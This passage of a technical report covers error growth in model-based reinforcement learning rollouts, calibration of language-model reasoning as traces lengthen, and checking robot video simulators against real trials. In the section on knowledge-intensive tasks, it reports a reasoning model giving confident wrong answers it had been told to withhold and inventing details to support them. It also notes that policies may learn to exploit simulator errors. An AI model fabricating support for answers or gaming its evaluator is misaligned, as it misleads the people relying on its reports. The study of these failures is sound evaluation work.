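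Suppose this last estimate is 20 points too high and γ is 0.99. The error adds about 19 points to the total after a 5-step rollout, but only about 1.5 after 256 steps. The longer rollout relies more on the model's predicted rewards, which helps if the model is accurate enough. Short rollouts probably worked for MBPO because its agent kept acting in the true environment, where an overrated action would soon produce less reward than estimated.

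NEUBAY still has to stop a rollout before the model becomes unreliable. It trains an *ensemble* of 100 world models, which learn from the same data but end up slightly different. Each rollout follows one of them. At every step, the program measures how much all 100 models' predictions differ, and it ends the rollout if they differ more than they ever did on the training data.

Earlier researchers had also varied rollout length. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a separate function to predict how much error would build up from each state. In a four-room maze where the model was wrong about one room, their agent planned further ahead in the other three. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapted MBPO's branched rollouts according to where the model seemed reliable.

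Ni and colleagues report rollout lengths for 23 tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. On 21 of them, the 75th percentile was between 64 and 512 steps. When the team cut rollouts at the 90th percentile of disagreement instead of the maximum, the average score on one group of 12 datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. The agents trained on these shorter rollouts greatly overestimated the value of their actions.

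The long rollouts also depended on the models' design. Each model used layer normalisation, which limited how far a predicted state could move in one step. In one test without it, the predicted states grew out of control after about ten steps.

Results were mixed across the 33 datasets. The scores below are averages, and higher is better. For the robotic arm and maze tasks, the comparison is with the best competing model-based method.

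| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking and running (D4RL) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking and running (NeoRL) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robotic arm | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the best average score yet reported on 7 of the 33 datasets, although only 3 of those improvements were statistically significant. It ranked among the best methods on 10 of the 18 datasets where the recorded behaviour was poor or fairly varied, but on only 3 of the 15 where the behaviour was competent but narrow.

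Long rollouts can therefore work without being the best choice in general. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by testing the resulting policies in the true environment. The methods they compared NEUBAY with are tuned the same way, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but an engineer with only the recordings could not have tuned NEUBAY like this.

### What ensemble disagreement misses

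NEUBAY's cut-off works only if the models disagree more when they are more wrong. But models trained on the same data can make the same mistake, just as language models often give the same wrong answer.

In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested this with a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block. They trained an ensemble of three world models and then changed the conditions during a run. When they made the floor slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual level, but disagreement among the models fell to 0.77 times its usual level. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2% of these runs, below its 5% false-alarm rate under normal conditions. Changing the lighting, which doesn't affect the block's motion, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

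The models received images and the robot's own speed, but they made little use of how the block had responded to earlier pushes, which would reveal a change in friction. Because all three models largely ignored this information, their predictions still agreed as their errors grew. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not help unless its members used this information.

The difference between each prediction and what happened next was a better warning sign, and it roughly doubled on the slippery floor. But measuring it requires a real observation after every step, and a planner has none while it is still simulating.

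Disagreement can be a poor guide in familiar conditions too. Its rank correlation with the physical error was 0.56 one step ahead, but fell almost to chance over a long rollout. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.678 for actions like those a trained policy would choose, but an inconclusive 0.027 for random actions.

Khan and Šiljak describe a possible explanation from Berger and colleagues, who studied a related type of world model. The states those models simulated tended to drift back towards familiar ones even when the real system did not. The models make similar predictions for familiar states, so the disagreement between them shrinks while the error grows.

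In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) found that disagreement ranked errors well for a four-legged robot even over long rollouts, with a correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps. This may be because the robot's sensors measure its joints and movement directly, whereas Khan and Šiljak's models worked from images. Singh also didn't change the robot's surroundings.

But the models' disagreement was much smaller than their errors. If it had been a well-calibrated measure of error, the truth would have been within one standard deviation of the prediction about 68% of the time. At 100 steps, the figure was only 4.6%. This was partly because the software gave every model the ensemble's average prediction as its next input, which kept the models from drifting apart. When Singh let each model continue from its own predictions, the figure rose to 33%.

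An engineer could therefore use this robot's disagreement scores to decide which simulated runs to distrust most, but not how much clearance the robot needs to avoid hitting a wall.

### Measuring error at each horizon

An evaluator can measure how far ahead a model is accurate by testing it on real sequences held out of training. She starts the model from a recorded state, gives it the recorded actions, and compares its predictions with the recorded states after 1, 10 and 100 steps, or whatever lengths the planner uses. *Multi-Timestep Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Paolo and colleagues, 2023) does this for every stretch of the required length in its test data.

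Overlapping stretches are not independent evidence, however. Singh had 10,000 rows of data from ten 20-second episodes, but they contained only 20 non-overlapping stretches of 400 steps. Uncertainty about a model's long-range accuracy should be based on those 20 stretches.

The evaluator should also compare the model with very simple forecasts, such as always predicting the average state or assuming that nothing will change. Singh compared two ways of training the same kind of model. One trained it only to predict the next step from real data, and the other trained it on its own rollouts. These are their errors after 368 steps, about seven seconds of walking, on two episodes kept out of training:

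| Forecast | Error relative to normal variation |
| --- | --- |
| Model trained on single steps | 3.8 |
| No change from the last state | 1.1 |
| Average state every time | 0.94 |
| Model trained on its own rollouts | 0.54 |

The model trained on single steps was slightly more accurate at predicting one step ahead on short test sequences. An evaluator who tested only one-step predictions could have chosen this model, even though its predictions at seven seconds were much worse than a constant guess.

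Replaying recorded actions tests the model without feedback. To test it with feedback, the evaluator runs the same policy in the model and in the real system from the same starting states, then compares the resulting states and total rewards. Old recordings are usually not enough, because a new policy will soon choose an action that the recorded policy did not.

If a planner will choose between plans using the model's estimates, the evaluator should also test the plans the planner chooses. The estimates might be right on average for a random sample of plans, as they were for the ten plans worth 100 points each, but too high for the chosen plan. She should include some trials in changed conditions, such as a heavier load or a worn part, which will also show whether disagreement rises when the errors do.

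Suppose the water company's agent builds a simulator that predicts each pump's wear from week to week. To test it without feedback, the company could enter the maintenance that 40 held-out pumps received and compare the predicted wear with inspection records after 1, 10 and 50 weeks. To test it with feedback, the company could apply a rule such as "replace the grease when vibration passes a set limit" both in the simulator and to some real pumps.

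The simulator might do badly on the first test and well on the second, because each grease change partly resets the wear and stops errors from building up. The company could then use it to compare similar maintenance rules, but not to predict the condition of a particular pump a year ahead. If the agent had searched thousands of rules for the cheapest, the company should expect to save less than the simulator predicts, and try the chosen rule on a few pumps before applying it to all 400.

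## What happens as written reasoning gets longer

The longer a model reasons in words, the more chances it has to make mistakes, which can build up as they do in a simulation. But it also has more chances to notice a mistake and go back to correct it.

### Counting the steps

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, the conclusion depends on all of them, and each step has a 99% chance of being right, independent of the others. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the model catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, the chance that a given step stays wrong falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance that the whole argument is right rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

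The same arithmetic shows how long an argument can get before it becomes unreliable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s when each step is right with probability p:

H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of 50%, H is 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 steps when p is 0.999. Raising step accuracy by less than one percentage point makes the feasible argument ten times as long, although a test of single steps would barely detect the improvement.

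Repairs help only if the model mostly leaves correct steps alone. If it fixes nine errors in ten but spoils one correct step in a hundred, the chance that the whole argument is right is 33%, slightly lower than with no checking.

Real arguments often do better than the formula predicts, partly because errors cluster. If a model makes no errors on nine problems in ten and gets 10% of its steps wrong on the tenth, its average step accuracy is 99%, but it completes 90% of 100-step problems without a mistake. Many steps are also unnecessary. If the conclusion depends on only 20 of the 100, the chance that those 20 are all correct is 82%. A model can also check a result by reaching it a second way, though both ways may share a mistaken assumption.

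### Continuing from earlier mistakes

The formula can also overestimate accuracy, because one error may make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

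Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, answered without written reasoning and was almost always right on the first turn. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have had an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake, but its success rate fell below 50% within 15 turns. The accuracy of individual turns also fell, although the researchers counted a turn as right if the model added the correct number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

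To find out why accuracy falls over many turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone does some harm. But accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. They call this *self-conditioning*, and suggest it arises because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. Using a larger model did not reduce the effect.

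Models that reasoned in writing before answering mostly avoided self-conditioning and could complete far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while the related reasoning model R1 completed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Completing 2,100 independent steps half the time requires about 99.97% accuracy per step.

Self-conditioning is therefore a weak reason to distrust a long trace from a current reasoning model. But the test involved looking up and adding numbers, which is much simpler than research. The models also received a correct plan, so the test could not show whether they would notice a wrong one.

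### Time horizons and checkable answers

Results on realistic tasks also show that long work can succeed. METR, which tests AI systems, gives models tasks that people have also been timed on. A model's *time horizon* is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour.

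The number of hours is uncertain because METR has to estimate how long each task takes a person. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different ways of handling this uncertainty changed the growth rate by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

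Checkable answers help in training, because developers can reward correct work automatically, and they can also help during a task. An agent writing software can run the program, read the error message and fix the fault. Each run is an external check that limits the growth of errors, much as restarting from a real state does in a rollout. An agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong can complete a 1,000-step task half the time if it repairs about 93% of its mistakes. Repairing that many is far easier when a failed test shows where the mistake is than when the agent can only reread its own argument.

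Results are weaker on tasks where success is harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also says that recent progress may have been slower on tasks that are hard to verify. A 27-hour time horizon on checkable tasks is therefore poor evidence that a model can reason reliably for that long without any check.

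### Reasoning models and calibration

If an evaluator can't check a conclusion, the model's stated confidence becomes more important. Studies disagree about whether longer reasoning makes it more trustworthy.

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models, which write long traces before answering, with non-reasoning versions of the same underlying models. Across six sets of questions, the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Greater knowledge doesn't fully explain the difference. On the general-knowledge set TriviaQA, a Qwen reasoning model was right 73% of the time and its non-reasoning version 72%, but the reasoning model's calibration error (ECE) was 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the non-reasoning version.

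The researchers then edited that model's TriviaQA traces, removed one feature at a time, and asked again for an answer and a confidence level.

| Trace given to the model | ECE | AUROC (discrimination) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.042 | 0.78 |
| Without its assessment of its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.76 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.84 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.73 |
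| No trace | 0.150 | 0.69 |

When only the steps supporting the final answer remained, the model was about as badly calibrated as with no reasoning. Most of the improvement in calibration seems to have come from the alternatives it had considered and rejected, which agrees with Podolak and Verma's findings on DeepSeek R1. Non-reasoning models also improved after the researchers showed them three examples of this style of reasoning.

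However, calibration did not reliably improve when Yoon and colleagues made reasoning models write more by adding "Wait," to the end of their traces.

### When more reasoning raises confidence too far

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) varied Gemini 2.5 Flash's *thinking budget*, the maximum number of tokens it could write before answering. They gave the model statements from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and asked it to guess the confidence label, from low to very high, that the IPCC's experts had given each one. With no thinking, its guesses were 6% too high on average, and with a budget of 384 tokens they were 21.3% too high. When it judged how strong the evidence was that various substances cause cancer, its average overestimate rose from 15.6% with no thinking to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens.

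These figures show only that the model overestimated the experts' confidence, since it was not asked how confident it was in its own guesses. Accuracy on the climate statements also changed unevenly. It was 41.7% without thinking, 45.0% at the best small budget, 35.7% at 768 tokens, and 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked models how confident they were in their answers and measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. They ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with three amounts of reasoning. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, going from the least reasoning to the most raised accuracy by 10.8% and reduced ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy improved only slightly and ECE got worse.

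They also examined the questions that a model got wrong at every level. Those answers are all wrong, so ECE equals the average stated confidence, which rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. That is a bad sign, but confidence in right answers may have risen by more, in which case the model would have become better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without access to search. For most of them, more reasoning did not consistently change accuracy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was one of the worst cases. Its share of wrong answers on SimpleQA was 25 percentage points higher at high effort than at low effort, and 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at low effort. The researchers didn't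 ask the model for probabilities, but they had told it to answer only when it was sure.

In one trace, the model first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then mentioned a CV and a list of award winners, neither of which it could look up, and ended up "fairly sure" of the date, which was wrong.

Across a set of such errors, the wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. Measured in tokens, though, it probably appeared later at high effort, because those traces were more than eight times as long. More worryingly, the model then kept returning to the wrong answer, often with invented details to support it.

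### Missing facts and unfinished work

One possible explanation is that longer reasoning helps when a model can work out the answer and does harm when it lacks a necessary fact. Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical reason why reasoning can't supply the fact. Let A be the right answer to a question, M the trained model, T everything the model writes, and R its final response. If the model has no outside source of information, then

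I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

Here I is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The response can't contain more information about the right answer than the trained model did. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training data and nothing else hints at it, the model has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, even after 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Reasoning can help with long multiplication, because a model that has learned the rules can apply them step by step to get the answer.

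The researchers tested this distinction by giving GPT-5 mini questions about obscure facts, with and without a search tool. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

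Search also raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the climate statements to 88.3%, but that result is less informative because the IPCC reports are online and show the expert label next to each statement.

Tasks where the model already has every fact it needs mostly fit the explanation. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, asked models to list every valid timetable, or every set of numbers that added up to a target. Models that reasoned briefly often found only a few solutions but were very confident they had found them all. With longer reasoning, models found more solutions and were less confident, so their calibration improved.

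But the explanation doesn't fit TriviaQA, where reasoning improved calibration while adding almost no correct answers. The inequality limits how often a model can be right, but the model can still answer "I don't know." Even when a missing fact explains why accuracy stays flat, it can't by itself explain why confidence rises.

The share of questions a model can already answer may be part of the reason. Yoon and colleagues tested a pair of Qwen models on two factual sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested the same pair on SimpleQA.

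| Questions | Accuracy of the reasoning model | ECE, ordinary model | ECE, reasoning model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.129 | 0.042 |
| NonambigQA | 49% | 0.297 | 0.195 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.623 | 0.702 |

These figures imply that the reasoning model's average confidence was roughly 70% to 80% on all three sets. That is about right for TriviaQA but far too high for SimpleQA, where the model got almost nothing right. Considering alternatives may have helped the model separate correct from incorrect answers on TriviaQA, but it did not bring the model's confidence down to match its accuracy on SimpleQA.

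The SimpleQA comparison also scores the two models on different sets of questions, because Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only for the questions each model answered. On SimpleQA and a second factual set combined, the ordinary model declined 2,492 questions and the reasoning model only 76. On questions that both answered, the gap was smaller, 0.591 against 0.640. Reasoning models also aren't always worse calibrated. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated on SimpleQA than the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3.

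Yoon and colleagues mostly compared reasoning models with non-reasoning ones, while Mei and colleagues compared longer reasoning with shorter reasoning. The model may consider the most useful alternatives in the first few hundred tokens, with later tokens adding less. Zhao and colleagues likewise note that turning reasoning on can help even when extending it doesn't. The climate results are an exception, since the model's guesses became too high within the first few hundred tokens.

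Zeng and colleagues found that longer traces on science questions were associated with lower accuracy and lower confidence. Hard questions probably cause all three, so comparing a model's long traces with its short ones doesn't show what would happen if the model spent longer on the same question.

### The lock-in proposal

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes a mechanism called *hypothesis lock-in*, in which a model settles on an answer early and then writes steps that fit it. Under this mechanism, the growing agreement within the trace makes the model more confident without making the answer more likely to be right. This would explain the gpt-oss-20b traces well.

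Their own experiment gives lock-in little support. They used 47 trick questions and could score only 574 of 1,368 responses. They varied the amount of reasoning for just one model, Llama-3.1-8B. With no reasoning, its average confidence was 49 percentage points higher than its accuracy. With the most reasoning, the gap was about half that, because accuracy had risen from 46% to 74%. If lock-in were happening, accuracy should have stayed flat while the gap widened.

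Hiremath and Hiremath claim that calibration got worse and then better. They base this on expected calibration error (ECE), but the values they report can't be right. ECE can never be smaller than the difference between average confidence and average accuracy, yet at the highest amount of reasoning they report an ECE of 0.015 and a difference of 0.245.

Some traces may still lock into an early answer. Guan and colleagues have a similar hypothesis, but they link early commitment to short reasoning and find that longer reasoning reduces it. Researchers could test this directly by adapting Sinha and colleagues' method. They would begin a trace with a plausible wrong answer, let the model continue under several reasoning budgets, and count how often it recovers. If lock-in gets worse with length, the model's stated confidence in the planted answer should rise with the budget while recoveries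 remain rare.

### Testing an agent at several budgets

An evaluator can find out how reasoning length affects a particular agent by asking it the same questions under several reasoning budgets. The questions need known answers that the agent can't look up, and the evaluator should separate questions the agent can work out from questions that depend on recalling a fact. She should record how many tokens the agent used, since it may stop well before the limit. She should also require an answer and a probability every time, because otherwise the agent may decline different questions at different budgets.

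Then she should plot accuracy and average confidence as separate lines for each kind of question. Suppose the water company asks its agent 100 questions that it can answer by calculating from supplied maintenance records, and 100 about the history of the pumps, for which it has no records. The invented results below list accuracy first, then average confidence.

| Budget in tokens | Calculation | Recall | All 200 questions |
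| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 55%, 75% | 30%, 55% | 42.5%, 65% |
| 2,000 | 70%, 80% | 31%, 65% | 50.5%, 72.5% |
| 8,000 | 82%, 86% | 30%, 75% | 56%, 80.5% |

Over all 200 questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy hardly changes, from 22.5 points at the smallest budget to 24.5 at the largest. But it shrinks from 20 points to 4 for calculations and grows from 25 to 45 for recall. The company should give the agent a large budget for calculations and the old records for questions about the pumps' history.

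The evaluator should also plot average confidence separately for right and wrong answers, because a gap alone wouldn't show whether the agent can tell them apart. If both lines rise together, the agent is becoming more confident whether or not it is right. If only the line for right answers rises, the extra reasoning is making its confidence more useful.

Small differences in accuracy between reasoning budgets may be due to chance. With 100 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. Using the same questions at every budget helps because the evaluator can count how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. If 15 answers improve and 3 get worse, longer reasoning is probably helping. If 9 improve and 9 get worse, accuracy stays the same, and any rise in average confidence is unjustified unless the agent was underconfident before.

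## Checking a simulator before trusting its predictions

Testing a robot on real hardware is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) cites a project in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. Many robotics researchers therefore test policies inside a learned video model. The policy chooses an action based on an image, the model generates the next few images, and the policy responds to those. This kind of simulator is unusually easy to check, because researchers can repeat its runs on a real robot.

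### Verification and validation

Engineers who simulate bridges or aircraft check their models in two ways. *Verification* means checking that the computational model fits its mathematical description, and *validation* that it accurately represents the real-world application. These definitions come from *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* by ASME, a professional society for mechanical engineers.

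Suppose a program simulates falling objects without air resistance. If the programmer typed 8.9 instead of 9.8 for the acceleration due to gravity, the program fails verification. Once she corrects the number, the program will predict the fall of a steel ball very well but will be far off for a feather, so validation always concerns a particular use. ASME's *VVUQ Intro Module Part 3 Validation* (2025) gives the example of a city traffic model, which engineers should compare with rush-hour data rather than data from a quiet Sunday morning. NASA (2024) assesses a simulation's capability and its results separately, and even a capable simulator can give a poor result under conditions nobody tested.

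A learned video model has no equations of motion, so verification means checking that its software and training did what the developers intended. A typical fault, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *DreamTrue*, is that many robot recordings have inaccurate camera positions. The commanded movement then doesn't line up with the arm in the video, and a model trained on these recordings may follow actions poorly. The team corrected the positions before training their model.

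A model can pass verification and still fail validation if its training goal doesn't suit its use. Liu, Zhu and colleagues point out in *GroundedDream* (2026) that video models usually learn to reduce error over the whole image. What happens in the small area where a gripper touches an object often determines whether a task succeeds, but that area contributes little to the total error.

### Pairing simulated and real trials

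Ma and colleagues' benchmark, WMBench, tests a video model in four steps:

1. Run several policies on a real robot. Record each starting scene, instruction and video, and whether the robot succeeded.
2. Train the video model on some of the recordings and hold out the test episodes, including their object layouts and starting positions.
3. Start the model from the first image of each held-out episode, and let the same policy act on the images it generates.
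4. Compare the simulated outcomes with the real ones.

Without the second step, the model might reproduce a recording it had already seen.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team reported a large test of this kind in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. The team adapted Veo 2, a video generator, to simulate a two-armed robot and compared eight versions of one policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a particular compartment of a box. The test used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some instructions contained typos or were in another language. People judged whether each 8-second simulated episode showed success. The team ran more than 1,600 real-world trials, including later tests in altered scenes.

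The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, but the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones. This may be because the generated videos sometimes went wrong while the robot was handling an object. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere.

Someone also has to decide whether each generated video shows success. Human judges are slow, so many teams use a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. The model's judgments also need to be checked. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested one such judge on 48 human-labelled episodes from real robots, half of them successes. This test shows whether the judge recognises success in real footage, but not how it handles errors in generated video, such as a cup that vanishes halfway through. Ma and colleagues trained a judge on generated videos, and it gave the same score as people on 87.8%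 of more than 5,000 videos.

An evaluator should also compare the kinds of failure, because a simulator can predict the right success rate but the wrong kinds of failure. In *WorldFailBench* (2026), the world model whose success rates agreed best with the reference had a correlation of 0.597 for success, but only 0.456 for planning failures and 0.348 for execution failures. A team that used this model to find out why its robot fails could fix the wrong part.

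### Why ranking is easier than calibration

Suppose three robot policies really succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time, and a simulator predicts 60%, 70% and 80%. The predicted and real rates lie on a straight line, so their correlation is 1, but the predictions are too high by an average of 30 percentage points. Someone could use this simulator to pick the best of the three policies, but if they required 75% success before using a robot, they would approve the third policy, which fails 40% of the time.

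Ranking is easier because an error that affects every policy equally cancels out in a comparison. The simulator in this example halves the differences between policies but keeps their order. The evaluator could find this pattern with a few real trials, then correct for it by doubling each simulated rate and subtracting 100 points. But this also doubles random errors, so a simulated rate that is off by 5 points gives a corrected rate that is off by 10.

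Robotics researchers often measure ranking errors with the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV). If the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, the violation for that pair is the difference between their real success rates. Otherwise it is zero. MMRV averages each policy's largest violation:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

MMRV ranges from 0 to 1, and lower is better. In the example it is 0. If the simulator had given the three policies success rates of 60%, 80% and 70%, it would have ranked the best two in the wrong order. Their real success rates differ by 0.20, so the three policies' largest violations would be 0, 0.20 and 0.20, and MMRV would be 0.13. If those two policies had real success rates of 58% and 60%, the same mistake would give an MMRV of only 0.013, because choosing the worse policy would lower the success rate by only two percentage points.

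MMRV doesn't measure calibration, so readers also need the average error. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports both. Its predicted success rates were off by 2.41 percentage points on average, and its only rank violation came from two policies that tied in the simulator but differed by one success on the real robot.

A high correlation can also hide a mistake among the best policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares eight policies in two learned models, using a conventional physics simulator as the reference. One of the learned models had a correlation of 0.91 with the reference, but these were its results for the top three policies:

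| Success in the reference | Success in the learned model |
| --- | --- |
| 79.0% | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | 69.3% |
| 85.0% | 66.7% |

The best policy looked like the worst of the three. The other learned model, PrimeSim, ranked all eight correctly and was within 7 points of the reference for each, so a learned model can be well calibrated.

Google DeepMind's team also used its simulator to predict which changes to a scene would reduce performance the most. The team edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, then built matching real scenes. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would reduce performance the least and the unfamiliar objects the most. The MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation 0.86, although the predicted success rates were again too low.

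The simulator can also help find dangers. In one simulated scene, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a red block. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still on the keyboard. When the team rebuilt such scenes with props, the real robot behaved the same way. The simulator's predicted success rates don't need to be accurate for this purpose, since a real test can check each danger it suggests. But the confirmed dangers don't show how many others the simulator missed.

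### Which policies the test included

A strong correlation may be due as much to wide differences between the policies as to the simulator's accuracy. The eight policies in the PrimeSim comparison had success rates from 29% to 85%, and a fairly crude simulator can distinguish a very bad policy from a very good one.

Suppose each simulated success rate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If two policies' real success rates differ by 20 points, the simulator will put them in the wrong order about 0.2% of the time, but if they differ by 2 points, it will do so about 39% of the time. Developers often need to choose between policies that are this close. The ranking from real trials is uncertain too, because a success rate near 50% measured over 80 trials has a standard error of about 5.6 points.

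*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) illustrates how little can be concluded from testing only a few policies. It compares two ways of scoring five policies in a conventional simulator, using 3,876 episodes. The MMRV against real-robot results was 0.064 for one scoring method and 0.056 for the other, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.09 to +0.10. More simulated episodes would not have helped much, because the interval reflects uncertainty about the real success rates.

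*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive agreement. The team took eight policies from RoboArena, a public leaderboard based on real-robot trials, and ran them in a video model for 30 seconds at a time. Across 4,186 simulated runs, the correlation with the leaderboard was 0.989. The rank correlation was 0.970, roughly what you would get by swapping two neighbours in a ranking of eight. The team used the policies whose code was public, so it did not pick them to make ranking easy.

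Part of this success came from the scoring. The judge gave each run 0 to 5 points for progress, including progress made before the video went wrong. When the judge could only mark success or failure, the rank correlation fell to 0.922. The points help rank policies but don't directly give a success rate.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft and a disaster site. The simulated scores still correlated at 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard. They interpret this as a sign that the simulator could evaluate policies for such places, but they had no real trials there for comparison. The simulated ranking would also have stayed the same if the model had failed to represent how a spacecraft differs from a kitchen.

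Combining tasks can also make agreement look better. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* reports a correlation over 51 policy-task pairs, from three policies on 17 tasks. If some tasks are much easier than others, a simulator could score well just by predicting which tasks are easier, even if its predictions didn't distinguish between the policies.

An evaluator should therefore test policies that are about as close together as the ones she will have to choose between. If developers trained any of those policies in the simulator, she should include some of them, because they may have learned to exploit its errors.

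### Visual realism and response to actions

Ma and colleagues compared seven video models and collected 324,000 short simulated segments from entries to a public competition. A complete episode had 20 to 30 segments, so this was about 11,000 to 16,000 episodes. People scored each episode from 0 to 3. It got 2 or 3 points if the outcome was right and 0 or 1 if it was wrong, depending in both cases on the quality of the video.

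The team concludes that it matters more for a simulator to respond faithfully to actions over long horizons than to look realistic in the short term. The clearest support comes from 40-second rollouts. The table gives each model's FID, a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones (lower is better).

| Model | First 8 seconds | Last 8 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVD | 143 | 419 |
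| Wan 2.2 | 216 | 267 |
| Wan 2.1 | 220 | 317 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 236 | 261 |
| LTX-Video | 258 | 295 |
| Wan 2.1 with added memory | 41 | 122 |

Among the five models without added memory, SVD looked the most realistic at first and the least realistic at the end, so anyone who judged them by short clips would have chosen the wrong model for long ones.

How a model received the robot's actions also made a large difference to how well the simulated arm followed the real arm's path. On a scale where higher is better, a version of Wan 2.1 with no information about the actions scored 0.158, and one that received them through cross-attention, a common way of feeding extra information into a network, scored only 0.162. The score rose to 0.353 when the team drew the actions as images lined up with the video. A developer can therefore supply the actions correctly and still get a model whose output barely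 depends on them.

In the team's other results, measures of visual quality had the highest average correlation with the human scores, 0.78, ahead of geometric accuracy at 0.71. This is partly because people gave an extra point for good video, but the results don't show that realism is unimportant. Measures of stability were misleading. Steadiness of the background had a correlation of −0.45 with the human scores, partly because a frozen image is perfectly steady whatever the robot does.

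### Success after actions that fail

The most serious fault in these simulators is that they often show a robot succeeding after an action that should fail. In one example from *DreamTrue*, the gripper misses an object, but the object rises with it. The policy then receives images of the object in the gripper and continues the task.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call this *optimism bias* and measure it as the share of failing actions after which the model shows success. They altered successful actions in six ways, such as gripping too weakly, letting go too early or overshooting the object, and tested 12 versions of various video models. Further training on a humanoid robot, mostly on successful demonstrations, had these effects on two sizes of a model called DreamDojo:

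| Model | Normal tasks completed | Failures shown as failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller, before | 14% | 48.7% |
| Smaller, after | 92% | 23.1% |
| Larger, before | 18% | 12.8% |
| Larger, after | 92% | 12.8% |

The smaller model had become worse at showing failures and the larger one was as bad as before, but a developer who tested only normal actions would have seen a huge improvement in both.

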